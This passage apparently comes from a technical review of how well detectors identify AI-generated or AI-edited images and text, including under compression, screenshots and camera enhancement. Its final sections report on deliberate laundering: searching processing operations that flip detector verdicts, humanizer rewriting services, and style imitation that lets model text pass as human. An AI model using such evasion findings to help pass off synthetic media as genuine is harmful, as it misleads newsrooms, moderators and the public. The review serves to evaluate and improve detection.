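Newer generators seem to leave a weaker trace even without restoration. On standard inpainting, Corvi2023's accuracy was 95% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 92% for the later SDXL and 88% for FLUX.1, whose autoencoder keeps more information. Accuracy was higher for systems that altered the background more. Four systems, counting RePaint, are too few to establish a general rule, but if autoencoders keep improving, ordinary inpainting may become almost as hard to detect as restored images are now.

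### What people notice

Damage outside the edited region also helps people recognize edited images. Nebioglu and colleagues showed 153 people 20 images each, one at a time, and asked whether each was real or AI-edited. They correctly identified 71.6% of the real photographs, 63.8% of the standard inpainted images and 56.2% of the restored ones.

The difference came mostly from faces. In portraits where the edit didn't touch the face, people recognised 70.6% of standard images but 55.1% of restored ones, presumably because the decoder had slightly distorted the face. In indoor scenes without faces, the rates were nearly equal, at 57.9% and 57.3%.

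The paper concludes that people are close to guessing on restored images and fail along with the detectors. But it compares 56.2%, the share of restored images that participants called edited, with 50%, which repeats the problem with B-Free's score. Participants called only 28.4% of real photographs edited, so they could still tell the two apart to some degree. With real and edited images weighted equally, their accuracy fell from about 68% to 64%. That is poor, but Corvi2023 and DDA lost roughly 40 points.

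### Training on restored images

If detectors have learned the wrong signal, the obvious remedy is to train them on images that lack it. Nebioglu and colleagues tried this with EfficientNet, a small image classifier. The last column shows its accuracy on restored images from FLUX.1, a generator whose images were not in the training data.

| Training images | Standard inpainting | Restored | Restored, unfamiliar generator |
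|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 95.2% | 56.7% | 54.1% |
| Half standard, half restored | 88.8% | 68.1% | 57.8% |
| One quarter standard, three quarters restored | 86.6% | 69.4% | 58.6% |

The best mixture gains about 13 points on restored images but loses almost nine on standard ones. Most of the gain disappears with an unfamiliar generator. A CLIP-based classifier trained only on restored images reached 75%, and ten times as much training data raised accuracy by 7.5 points.

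Further training on restored images also improved B-Free only modestly. Its overall accuracy on these images rose from 81% to 85%, and its detection rate for small regions rose from 56% to 65%. Training it on standard inpainting instead lowered its accuracy on restored images to 63%, which suggests that more of the usual training data can make this weakness worse.

The researchers conclude that solving the problem requires a different type of detector. Their experiments support this for networks that shrink a picture and classify it as a whole, but the researchers didn't train a network designed to compare one part of a photograph with another.

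Uluirmak and Kurban tried a more direct correction, training networks on sets of three pictures: an edited image, a real photograph with matching processing, and the untouched original. After this training, Mesorch, a network that marks manipulated regions, flagged about 7% of photographs passed through an autoencoder and 5.5% of untouched ones. So a network can learn to ignore the trace if its training includes real photographs that contain it.

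Local edits remained hard to detect. Mesorch separated them from the processed real photographs with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding a penalty whenever an edited image failed to score clearly above its processed counterpart raised the AUROC to 0.86, but Mesorch then marked the edited regions less accurately on average. The two researchers present the method as a lightweight option whose benefit depends on the detector.

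### Detectors trained on many generators

*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. It tested three networks on 337,272 inpainted images and 30,620 real ones. The networks had been trained to separate real photographs from fully generated images from many different models, and received no further training for inpainting.

The best network, built on the vision model DINOv3, had an AUROC of 0.86 on the collection BR-Gen, where earlier detectors had reached at most 0.64. But its AUROC was 0.69 on TGIF, the predecessor of TGIF2, and 0.52 on TGIF2. All three networks were near chance when the edited region covered less than 5% of the image and did much better above 20%. The DINOv3 network matched its performance on wholly generated images only when the region covered about 65% of the image.

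This fits the results of Nebioglu and colleagues better than the contrast in tone suggests. BR-Gen contains spliced images, so the detector can't have relied on a rebuilt background there. Some of its images also come from generators that don't use a diffusion autoencoder, and the DINOv3 network detected those with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89. Broad training evidently teaches a network to recognise some generated content if the image contains enough of it. B-Free's detection of nearly all large edits in restored images supports this.

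The effect of size is less certain than it appears from the figures, because the test doesn't fully separate it from the effect of the generator. Regions made by the four older BR-Gen methods covered 56% of the image on average, while those from the newer FLUX.1 and Adobe Firefly covered 5.5%.

The paper contradicts itself on fully regenerated images. Its conclusion says that detection is particularly strong when the model regenerates the whole image, but two sentences later it says that performance degrades on fully regenerated images. The numbers also conflict. On the regenerated images in TGIF, the DINOv3 network had AUROCs of 0.95 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.91 for SDXL, but in a comparison across all the collections, it scored 0.60 on "full regeneration" and 0.71 on "masked inpainting".

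The conflict probably comes from how the paper sorts the images. It classifies editing methods by generator, although the same generator can produce both spliced and fully regenerated images. One system listed under full regeneration produced only spliced images in TGIF. The "full regeneration" group also includes the generators with the smallest regions. The TGIF test is the better guide because it used only images that really were regenerated, and its result agrees with the idea that a rebuilt background makes an edit easier to detect.

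Even then, the detector has to recognise the trace. Judging by the sizes of its subsets, about half of the TGIF2 images in the test were fully regenerated, yet all three networks performed near chance. FLUX.1 made all of those images. In Mareen and colleagues' own test, B-Free still detected fully regenerated FLUX.1 images with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.88, down from about 1.00 for Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL.

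### Marking the generated region

Localisation programs, which mark the manipulated pixels, have almost the opposite strengths. They often look for an area whose noise or compression history differs from the rest of the picture. Pasting a generated region into an original photograph creates such a difference, but rebuilding the whole picture removes most of it.

Mareen and colleagues tested eight of these programs on photographs edited by six generators. The table shows the three programs with the highest pixel-level F1 scores on spliced images.

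| Program | Spliced images | Fully regenerated images | Fully regenerated, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 | – |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.74 |

Nebioglu and colleagues call detecting restored images an open problem. That seems right for detectors that judge the whole picture, but CAT-Net found spliced regions of the same basic type very accurately. Using a whole-image detector together with a program that locates edited regions might therefore catch many edits that either would miss alone.

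The false-positive rate of such a combination is a serious concern. Mareen and colleagues computed F1 only on manipulated images, so their scores don't count regions wrongly marked in real photographs. Uluirmak and Kurban ran six localisation programs, not including CAT-Net, on BG-REAL without further training. At thresholds chosen to balance the two kinds of error, the programs flagged 7–29% of real photographs and caught only 21–60% of edited ones. The best F1 on local edits was 0.27 without further training and 0.44 with it. The researchers resized every photograph before editing and saved most of the results as JPEGs, which may have weakened the differences that these programs rely on.

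Further training on regenerated images helped TruFor and MMFusion a great deal in Mareen and colleagues' test, but the programs also learned which regions people tend to edit. If all the training edits replaced objects, the programs tended to mark objects as edited. In one example, a model had regenerated a rectangle in the background of a tennis photograph, and TruFor marked the untouched racket instead. Adding randomly placed rectangles to the training data reduced this bias. The programs still did poorly on images from generators not used in their training, and one trained only on SDXL images scored at most 0.19 on such images.

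Many localisation scores come from tests that exclude fully regenerated images. *EDGER* (2026) and *Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer* (2026) both test their methods on spliced images instead. A newsroom can't infer from a good score on such a test how the method would handle a picture that came straight out of a decoder.

When an editor replaces the whole background, localisation programs can mark the genuine person or object instead. On BG-REAL, programs trained on older forgeries tended to make this mistake, probably because the subject resembled something pasted into the scene. After further training they marked the background correctly, but a program could get a perfect score on these pictures by outlining the subject and marking everything else, so scores on small local edits are a better test of forensic skill.

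Instruction-based editors add another difficulty, because the user types a request and doesn't select a region. *LocateEdit-Bench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 231,000 images from four such editors. The best program was SegFormer, a general-purpose network for outlining objects. After it was trained on images from all four editors, its markings overlapped with the correct regions by 77% on average. When training used images from only one editor, performance fell substantially on the others. The correct regions came from software that outlined the object named in the request. The scores may therefore partly reflect skill at outlining likely objects, and the benchmark misses any changes an editor made elsewhere in the picture.

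More varied training data helps with unfamiliar edits. In *GIFTBench*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 115,013 manipulated images covering AI editing, object removal, and copying from the same or another photograph. Programs trained on one of these methods and tested on another mostly missed the edited region and seldom marked the wrong one. When TruFor was trained on the whole collection instead of an older set, its average F1 on twelve outside collections rose from 0.42 to 0.56. Its F1 rose from 0.09 to 0.57 on BR-Gen but fell from 0.32 to 0.16 on NIST16, an older collection of conventional forgeries.

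## Images processed after capture or generation

By the time a picture reaches a newsroom or a moderator, a messaging app has often compressed it, a website has resized it, and someone may have taken a screenshot of it. Each of these steps can weaken the fine traces that many detectors depend on.

### What processing does to the pixels

A JPEG encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength F of each pattern to a multiple of a step size q:

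stored strength = q × round(F / q)

A pattern weaker than half a step (q/2) disappears. The encoder uses larger steps for fine patterns, because viewers hardly notice those patterns, and lower quality settings make all the steps larger. Sensor noise and the marks left by generators are faint and mostly fine, so they are among the first things compression removes.

Resizing has a similar effect. When software shrinks a picture to half its size, each new pixel is a weighted average of several old ones, and any pattern that repeated every two or three pixels is lost. Enlarging fills in new pixels from their neighbours, which leaves a regular pattern that can resemble the marks of a generator. Blurring also averages pixels, and averaging over 3 × 3 pixels cuts independent noise to a third of its strength.

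A screenshot usually resizes the image and saves it again, and often includes captions and buttons. Photographing a screen changes the image more, because the camera adds its own sensor noise, distortion and processing marks. If the screen shows a generated picture, the new file is a real photograph of that picture.

These changes cause errors in both directions. A detector that relies on a generator's marks misses generated images when processing removes those marks. A detector that treats missing camera noise as a sign of generation flags real photographs that have lost their noise. Developers tend to set the decision threshold on clean images, so anything that shifts the scores of real photographs changes the false-positive rate, even if the detector still ranks images well.

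### Sending images through apps and photographing screens

To measure these effects, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, built RRDataset from 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images of wars, disasters, politics, everyday life and other subjects. They sent every image two to six times through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, Facebook and X. For a separate version, they re-digitised every image by scanning a printout or by photographing a printout, screen or projection.

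They tested 17 detectors and ten general-purpose chatbots that accept images. The table shows the percentage of images that seven of these systems flagged.

| System | AI images: original | AI images: sent | AI images: re-digitised | Real images: original | Real images: sent | Real images: re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 94 | 93 | 64 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| DIRE | 90 | 90 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
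| AIDE | 79 | 75 | 76 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| GramNet | 81 | 79 | 79 | 25 | 24 | 38 |
| Fusing | 87 | 7 | 31 | 8 | 1 | 26 |
| SAFE | 98 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 79 | 69 | 7 | 10 | 23 |

The detector SAFE caught nearly all the original AI images but almost none after they had been sent through messaging apps a few times. It also flagged fewer real photographs, so a user who watched only for false alarms would think it had improved. Of the 17 detectors, 12 flagged fewer real photographs after the images were sent, and 14 caught fewer AI images. The most common error on forwarded images is therefore failing to flag the generated ones.

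Re-digitising real photographs caused seven of the 17 detectors and nine of the ten chatbots to flag more of them as AI-generated. GPT-4o's false-positive rate tripled, although the chatbots in this test are now old.

A detector that handles one kind of processing may fail on another. DIRE, which measures how well a diffusion model can reconstruct a picture, was unaffected by the apps but missed 99% of the re-digitised AI images. AIDE was the most consistent detector, but it flagged a fifth of real photographs as AI-generated even before any processing.

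Li and colleagues had trained all but one of these detectors further on part of RRDataset, and most would do worse without that training. DRCT averaged 90% accuracy across the three versions, but when Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on RRDataset with its published weights in *WildAIGC-Bench*, its balanced accuracy was 60%. Balanced accuracy gives real and AI images equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

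People also missed AI images and mistook real photographs for AI. Among the 192 participants in the RRDataset study, those who judged news-type scenes recognised 46% of the original AI images, 23% of the sent ones and 29% of the re-digitised ones. They wrongly flagged 16%, 21% and 35% of the real photographs in the same three groups. After seeing a few labelled examples, they recognised 42% of the sent AI images and flagged slightly fewer real ones. Everyone saw the examples, so some of the gain may come from practice.

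In the same group, 89% said they tend to call an image AI-generated when in doubt. Li and colleagues see this as a crisis of trust, but the participants called most of the AI images real, which suggests the opposite.

### How one resize removes a trace

RRDataset shows that processing makes detectors perform worse, but doesn't isolate the signal that gets lost. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) studies a single signal, the tendency of an image produced by a diffusion model's autoencoder to change little when it passes through the autoencoder again.

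This trace is specific to the particular decoder. With the false-positive rate set at 5%, a score based on Stable Diffusion 1.4's own decoder detected 99% of that model's images, while a score based on a fine-tuned version of the decoder detected 26% of them. The official release of SDXL contains two versions of its autoencoder with slightly different weights. The score detected all the SDXL images in the test when it was based on one version and 7% when it was based on the other.

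Pandey then trained two small detectors on real photographs and their autoencoder copies, without any generated images. One uses only the image, and the other compares the image with its copy. The comparing detector identified 97% of unprocessed images from three generators. Shrinking the images by a quarter lowered its detection rate by only 3 points, but shrinking them and then saving them as medium-quality JPEGs lowered it by 19 points and the other detector's rate by 22.5. Enlarging the images by half lowered the comparing detector's rate by 24.5 points. In these tests Pandey reset the threshold on real photographs with the same processing, so the drops aren't due to a badly placed threshold.

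In a test on a larger set of generators, a mild blur lowered the two detectors' scores by 22 and 27 points. SimLBR, a detector that uses more general features and was trained on 162,000 generated images, lost 8 points when images were blurred, and its score barely changed when they were resized or compressed. The losses of 19 to 27 points therefore apply to detectors trained on the autoencoder trace, not to trained detectors in general.

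Leaving the threshold unchanged creates the opposite problem of flagging too many real photographs. After the photographs were saved as JPEGs, Pandey's detectors flagged 15–19% of them instead of the intended 5%, while SimLBR still flagged about 5%.

Blurred images show why it is hard to prevent both false positives and missed AI images. AEROBLADE, an older method that measures how accurately an autoencoder reproduces a picture, flagged 48% of slightly degraded real photographs because blurry pictures are easy to reproduce. Pandey avoided this by including blurred real photographs in the training data. Without them, the comparing detector's false-positive rate on degraded photographs rose from 4% to 40%. But a detector trained not to treat blur as a sign of AI also misses more blurred AI images.

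The same study found a flaw in Chameleon, a collection of web images that many researchers use as a realistic test. All 14,863 real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images is. A program could get an almost perfect score by checking only the width.

When Pandey resized the generated images to match the real ones, SimLBR's detection rate fell from 84% to 76%. About 6 points of that drop came from the extra processing and 2 from losing the size cue, judging by a control version that was resized and saved the same way but kept the original shapes. Detectors that shrink every picture to a fixed square therefore gained little from the size difference, but a detector that uses the file's dimensions could exploit it fully.

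### Training on degraded images

If processing removes the evidence that detectors learned to use, an obvious remedy is to train them on processed images. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a detector called REM this way in *Beyond Artifacts*. They also built a test collection, RealChain, from 7,000 real and 7,000 generated images. Each image went through a random chain of steps such as uploads and downloads on phones and computers, filters, stickers, crops and screenshots.

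REM trains on real photographs and near-copies of them, made by adding a little noise to a compressed version of each photograph and rebuilding it with an autoencoder. Training also degrades pictures and penalises the network if its description of a picture shifts relative to that of a fixed reference network. Removing this consistency step lowered balanced accuracy on the degraded images by 16 points.

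| Detector | AI images flagged, clean | AI images flagged, after the chain | Real images flagged, clean | Real images flagged, after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 87.9% | 83.0% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| DDA | 88.2% | 52.4% | 10.5% | 20.7% |
| DRCT | 42.3% | 18.9% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| SAFE | 24.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

REM keeps most of its recall, which is an advance over DDA, but its false-positive rate almost triples, to about one real photograph in seven. A platform that relied on REM to check forwarded images would wrongly flag many real photographs as AI-generated.

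More than half of REM's advantage over DDA probably comes from a newer base network and degraded training images, which other developers could adopt without the rest of the method. Liu and colleagues trained REM's base network on DDA's training data, with the same simulated degradations. This version's balanced accuracy after the chain was 77%, compared with 66% for the published DDA and 84% for REM.

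Pandey had less success adding random resizing and compression to the training data. This raised detection of enlarged images from 73% to 85%, but it didn't help on Chameleon, and false alarms on resized real photographs roughly doubled. Such training seems to work best for the kinds of processing it includes.

*Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes CuRe, a detector whose training task is different. Instead of labelling pictures "real" or "AI", the network receives blends

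blend = (1 − α) × real image + α × generated image

and has to predict α, a random number between 0 and 1. The developers then measure which of the network's 1,024 feature dimensions, or combinations of them, respond to a change from real to generated. They keep the 128 directions that respond most strongly compared with blends of two real or two generated images, and train a simple classifier on those. The idea is that a network that must estimate α can't rely as easily on crude differences between the two collections, such as their subjects or file formats.

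Much of the gain seems to come from the new task. On the AIGIBench collection, CuRe reached a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 80% for the same base network with ordinary two-way training. When the developers compressed, resized or blurred the images, CuRe lost little accuracy and beat four strong competitors in most settings.

That test applied only one kind of processing at a time. CuRe's scores of 82% on RRDataset and 80% on RealChain are better guides to how it handles forwarded images, because images in those datasets go through several steps. Its training images all came from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, so its results on newer generators are impressive.

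CuRe's training blends look like double exposures, in which every pixel is partly real and partly generated. A photograph with one generated region looks different, so α does not measure the share of such a photograph that a machine made. The AIGIBench test covered only fully generated images, and it is unknown whether CuRe's score would rise with the size of an inpainted region.

### Combining several copies of an image

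A viral picture exists in many versions, and a detector may give each one a different score. Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, propose a method called QuAD that uses all of them. It runs an existing detector on every copy, estimates how degraded each copy is, and adds up the evidence:

total = Σ log [ p(score | quality, AI) / p(score | quality, real) ]

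If the total is above zero, the verdict is "AI". A sharp copy whose score is nine times as common among AI images of that quality as among real ones adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the total. A badly degraded copy whose score is equally common in both groups adds nothing. The method estimates these frequencies from labelled images by fitting a bell curve to the scores of each class, with a centre and width that depend on quality.

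For a controlled test, the researchers made 124 progressively degraded copies of each of 1,100 images. They also collected 9,646 copies of 162 viral images from the web. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of six detectors.

| What the detector uses | Simulated copies | Viral images |
|---|---|---|
| One random copy | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| Average score of all copies | 73.2% | 63.0% |
| The copy with the best estimated quality | 77.3% | 66.1% |
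| The oldest copy found | – | 67.3% |
| QuAD | 81.6% | 70.3% |

Averaging the scores barely helps, because the many bad copies outweigh the few good ones. On 162 viral images, QuAD's advantage over using the oldest copy was only 3 points, and one of the six detectors did slightly worse with QuAD than with a random copy. Choosing the largest file also worked poorly in the simulated test, since that file may be an enlarged version of a heavily compressed copy.

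The formula treats the copies as independent evidence, but they all come from the same original. If the detector misjudges that original, a hundred copies may repeat the error, so the total overstates how certain the verdict is. Guillaro and colleagues leave deliberately altered copies to future work.

### Images that circulated as evidence

WildAIGC-Bench suggests that robustness to processing is not enough, because processing is not the main reason detectors fail on images from the web. To build it, Yu and colleagues searched news sites, fact-checks and social media for images that people had shared as photographs. Reviewers accepted an AI image only if they had evidence about that particular picture, such as the creator's disclosure, the unedited original or a published investigation. They did not use detectors to choose the images. The collection has 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images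 and 638 real photographs of similar subjects.

The researchers tested 24 detector configurations: ten conventional image detectors, six language models specialised in image forensics, and eight general-purpose chatbots. Here are seven of them:

| System | AI images flagged | Real images flagged | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy on RRDataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% | 90.7% |
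| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% | 71.9% |
| DDA | 37.7% | 8.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% | – |

The PE-518 row is the most informative. Yu and colleagues trained this detector with blurred, noisy and compressed images, and it performs well on the forwarded and re-photographed pictures in RRDataset, but it missed more than three quarters of the fakes among the circulating images. Its AUROC on those images was 0.57, close to chance, so no other threshold would have separated fakes from real images well.

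Something other than ordinary processing must therefore make these images hard for detectors. Small edits and unfamiliar generators are likely causes, but the benchmark can't separate the two because the history of most of the images is unknown. The test also didn't include REM or CuRe.

For 37% of the AI images, at least 18 of the 24 configurations returned "real". In one example, someone had added a bus to a photograph of a flyover in Mumbai so that the bus seemed stuck where the lanes narrow. Twenty configurations classified the image as real. In another case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. No configuration classified both the edited photograph and the original correctly.

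The collection contains 20 such pairs of an edit and its original. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged both pictures correctly in eight pairs, more than any other system. In 17 pairs, most configurations accepted both pictures. B-Free gave the edit a higher score than the original in 13 pairs but got both verdicts right in only four, so its score often rose slightly with the edit, but not enough to cross the threshold.

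Another 24 pairs match a fabricated picture with a real photograph of the same event. The best systems judged both pictures correctly in 12 pairs. Based on Gemini's overall error rates, we would expect about 14, so the shared event doesn't seem to make the task much harder. The main problem is still that detectors miss fabrications.

Screenshots affect conventional detectors and chatbots differently. Yu and colleagues tested 126 AI images both in the post as they found it and cropped to the picture. Cropping raised the conventional detectors' average recall by 5 points, probably because captions and buttons had only interfered with detection. It lowered the chatbots' recall by 13 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 62% to 34%, because the chatbots had been using generator watermarks and captions at the edges. The chatbots' recall fell by 45 points on 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign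 of AI generation and text about the claim, but hardly changed on 35 posts where it removed neither.

Chatbots can also use general knowledge. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived the 2025 wildfires, while GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it as consistent with a hillside fire. Compressing an image doesn't weaken this kind of evidence, but it doesn't help with pictures of private events. Some of the chatbots' training data may also have included a fact-check of the same picture. But all eight ran with little or no reasoning, and the test didn't include stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so current systems can probably do better.

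Yu and colleagues describe an image that AI had reconstructed from low-resolution footage, adding clear facial and clothing details that the recording didn't contain. All but one of the 24 configurations classified it as real, making it the most widely missed of the examples they describe. That classification is partly defensible, since the event took place and a camera recorded it. But anyone using the image to identify a person would be relying on facial details that AI had generated.

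### Cameras that generate detail

Some phones now do something similar when they take a picture. In *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026), at the University of Toronto and Samsung, show errors that generative models can introduce in digital zoom and low-light photos. In one example, the zoom changed an R and an M on a licence plate into an A and an N, and made an 8 look like a B. In another, it altered the gaze, mouth and teeth of a face. Low-light enhancement made a picture of a QR code more attractive, but the code no longer scanned.

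These errors result from how developers train the models. When the sensor hasn't recorded enough detail, many sharp pictures are consistent with the data, and a model trained only to minimize pixel error blurs them together. To get sharp results, developers also reward the model for realistic pictures, so it fills in one plausible version. This is usually harmless for leaves or brickwork, but it can change what the picture shows when the missing detail is in letters or faces.

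An earlier method stored a map of the pixels that the camera's AI might have invented. Masud and colleagues instead let anyone who has the image file recover the picture as it was before the generative step. At capture, while the camera still has both versions, it briefly trains a very small network to turn the final picture back into the earlier one. It then saves the 180 KB network in the image file.

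The researchers compared this with an ordinary restoration network that has no stored data about the particular picture. They measured accuracy in decibels, where higher is better. At 33 dB, a pixel is typically off by about 6 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, and at 23 dB by about 18.

| Enhancement | Recovery with stored data | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom, natural scenes | 33.0 dB | 32.3 dB |
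| Zoom, text | 31.3 dB | 27.2 dB |
| Low light | 36.3 dB | 23.0 dB |

The stored data makes a large difference for low light and text but hardly any for natural scenes. For the zoom tests, the researchers used publicly available models as stand-ins for a phone's own software, so results on real phones may differ. The method also depends on the stored data staying with the picture, and a screenshot creates a new file without it.

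A photograph like this is mixed content from the start, even if its owner only pressed the shutter. Yu and colleagues instructed the chatbots to count AI enhancement as "fake", so a night picture straight from such a phone would get that label. A newspaper would probably still call it a photograph, unless the enhancement had changed a detail such as a number plate. Many of the real images used to train and test detectors come from collections such as ImageNet and COCO, which predate these cameras, so false-positive rates measured on those images don't show how often a detector would flag an ordinary zoomed or low-light picture from a new phone.

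## Testing detectors against deliberate laundering

A messaging app compresses every picture in much the same way, however a detector would score the result. Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph may apply similar compression, but can try several versions and keep the one that scores lowest. Laundering differs from incidental processing in this selection, even when the operations are identical, and the selection changes what a test has to measure. If x is an AI-generated item and t(x) is the same item after a change t, then

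recall after incidental processing = average over t of P(detector flags t(x))

recall after laundering = P(detector flags t(x) for every t that the person tries)

For the same set of changes, the share of items a detector catches on every attempt can't be higher than its average recall, and further attempts can lower that share but never raise it. Suppose each attempt has a 3% chance of getting past the detector, independently of the others. The detector's average recall is 97%, but after 75 attempts on each item, it has caught only about 10% of the items every time. Real attempts on one item tend to succeed or fail together, so the share usually falls more slowly.

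The image detector AIDE lost only a few points of recall on the forwarded and re-photographed pictures in RRDataset. But in *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found one image-processing operation that made AIDE miss every generated image it had previously recognised. The RRDataset test used a version of AIDE that had been further trained on similar pictures, which may explain part of the difference.

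### Imitating a particular writer

Laundering can start with the prompt, when someone asks a model for prose that doesn't read like a model's. Epoch AI measured this using work by 99 published writers of blogs, fiction and scientific papers. It took five passages of about 500 words from each writer, all written before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one piece in every writer's style and another on the same topic from a plain prompt.

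| Passages | Number | Pangram's errors | GPTZero's errors | Originality.ai's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| AI, plain prompt | 297 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| AI, imitating an author | 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Scientific writing within the imitations | 99 | 25 (25%) | 24 (24%) | 29 (29%) |

The three detectors together missed only one scientific passage written from a plain prompt, so scientific subjects alone can't explain the last row. Perhaps scientific prose follows such strong conventions that a model given a few samples can reproduce most of what makes the writing look human. Fiction was much harder to disguise. Pangram missed one of 99 imitations and GPTZero missed two.

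The models had one attempt per passage and no feedback from any detector. The miss rates therefore apply to someone who uses the first result without running it through a detector. A person who checked and tried again would probably evade detection more often.

### Rewriting services

The two earlier tests of commercial "humanizers" disagreed about whether Pangram or GPTZero resists them better. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), a third study, by Pangram researchers, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing programs and tested detectors on student essays. At a 5% false positive rate, rewriting cut GPTZero's recall from 99.7% to 60.0% and Binoculars' from 94.2% to 28.2%.

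The three researchers also trained two versions of a detector of their own, one with humanized text in its training data and one without.

| Result on essays | Trained without humanized text | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanized AI essays flagged, threshold 0.5 | 73.1% | 97.5% |
| Human essays flagged, threshold 0.5 | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Humanized AI essays flagged, 5% false positives | 95.7% | 98.3% |

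At the default threshold of 0.5, the extra training seems to add 24 points of recall, but the retrained detector also flags about 12 times as many human essays. At an equal false-positive rate it gains less than 3 points, so most of the improvement at the default threshold comes from flagging more text of every kind. The gain might be larger at a stricter false-positive rate, but the paper doesn't report one. Pangram describes the same trade-off. It says some of its internal models catch humanized text almost perfectly, but it holds them back because they flag more human writing.

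Services that rewrite machine text to evade detectors vary widely in effectiveness. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, analysed a public leaderboard on which 11 commercial services had rewritten 33 machine texts and seven commercial detectors had scored the results. The average probability that the detectors assigned to "human" ranged from 0.13 for the least effective service to 0.96 for the most effective. A vendor can therefore make a detector look strong or weak by choosing which service to test.

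Rewriting can also make a text easier for one detector to identify and harder for another. In a separate experiment on texts from US federal agencies, Wang and colleagues took human passages that a model had restyled and ran them through an open rewriting model. Two detectors then got better at telling the texts from the human originals. The AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT rose from 0.57 to 0.69, and that of Binoculars rose from 0.54 to 0.65. The AUROC of Jev, a general-purpose decision model, fell from 0.94 to 0.86. Jev was still the best of the five detectors in the experiment, but at a threshold of 0.5 it also flagged 24% of the human originals.

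### Searching for a change that works

For WildFakeToolBench, Li and colleagues collected advice on image editing from public websites and had a language model turn it into 156 simple processing operations. None requires special hardware or knowledge of a particular detector. They assume an adversary who sees only the detector's verdict, "real" or "AI", not its score.

The test used 105 images from five generators. The researchers applied each operation to each image at five settings and counted a success if any setting changed the verdict from "AI" to "real" without distorting the picture too much. They then picked eight strong operations and tried every set of four, including all smaller combinations within a set. Each set allows up to 75 versions of an image.

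| Detector | AI images recognised at the start | Success, average operation | Success, best operation | Success, best set of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 101 of 105 | 3% | 46% | 92% |
| SIDA-13B | 99 of 105 | 5% | 25% | 69% |
| FakeShield | 64 of 105 | 12% | 47% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 of 105 | 22% | 67% | 87% |
| CommForensics | 48 of 105 | 22% | 96% | 100% |
| AIDE | 85 of 105 | 23% | 100% | 100% |

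The success rates cover only images the detector recognised at the start. Someone who could try many operations and check each result would usually succeed, but a single operation chosen at random would usually fail, especially against FakeVLM.

The figures in the last two columns are somewhat too high as a forecast for new images, because the researchers chose the best operations using the same 105 images on which they report success. GPT-5.6 Luna provides a partial check, since its results weren't used to choose the eight operations. Each of the 70 possible sets of four operations still got more than half of the images Luna had recognised past it, so the weakness isn't just a result of how the operations were chosen.

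WildFakeToolBench contains no real photographs, so it can't measure false positives, and a program that called every picture "AI" would get a perfect score. This matters for FakeVLM, which looks fairly resistant to single operations but flagged about half of the real photographs in WildAIGC-Bench as AI.

### Stating the label and building matched versions

The three sets of measurements use different labels, thresholds and numbers of attempts, so they can't be compared to find which detector is hardest to fool. To allow that comparison, testers need to make several choices before running any detector, starting with the correct label and the labelling threshold τ.

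This choice is more awkward than usual for laundered text, because some people run their own writing through a humanizer. Masrour and colleagues labelled such texts "human" in their training data so that the detector would learn to ignore the rewriting. Under a rule with τ near zero, the correct label is "AI", so a detector that had learned to ignore the rewriting perfectly would misclassify all of these texts.

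The tester must also decide in advance how to count a verdict of "mixed". In Epoch AI's test, only a plain "AI" verdict counted as catching an AI passage. Under this rule, Pangram missed 30 of the 297 imitations, or 10.1%. It labeled 12 of those 30 "mixed", so counting "mixed" as a detection leaves 18 misses, or 6.1%. The same change lowers GPTZero's miss rate from 10.8% to 8.8%. Neither detector labeled any of the 495 human passages "mixed", so the looser rule adds no false positives on this collection. It might add many elsewhere, since false positives on applicants' pre-ChatGPT essays rose sharply when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI.

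Once the label is fixed, the tester builds several versions of each source: the human original, an AI-generated counterpart, and mixed versions with different shares of machine-made content. This extends ARB's matched design. The tester then applies each alteration in the test to every version, including the human original, and keeps an unaltered copy.

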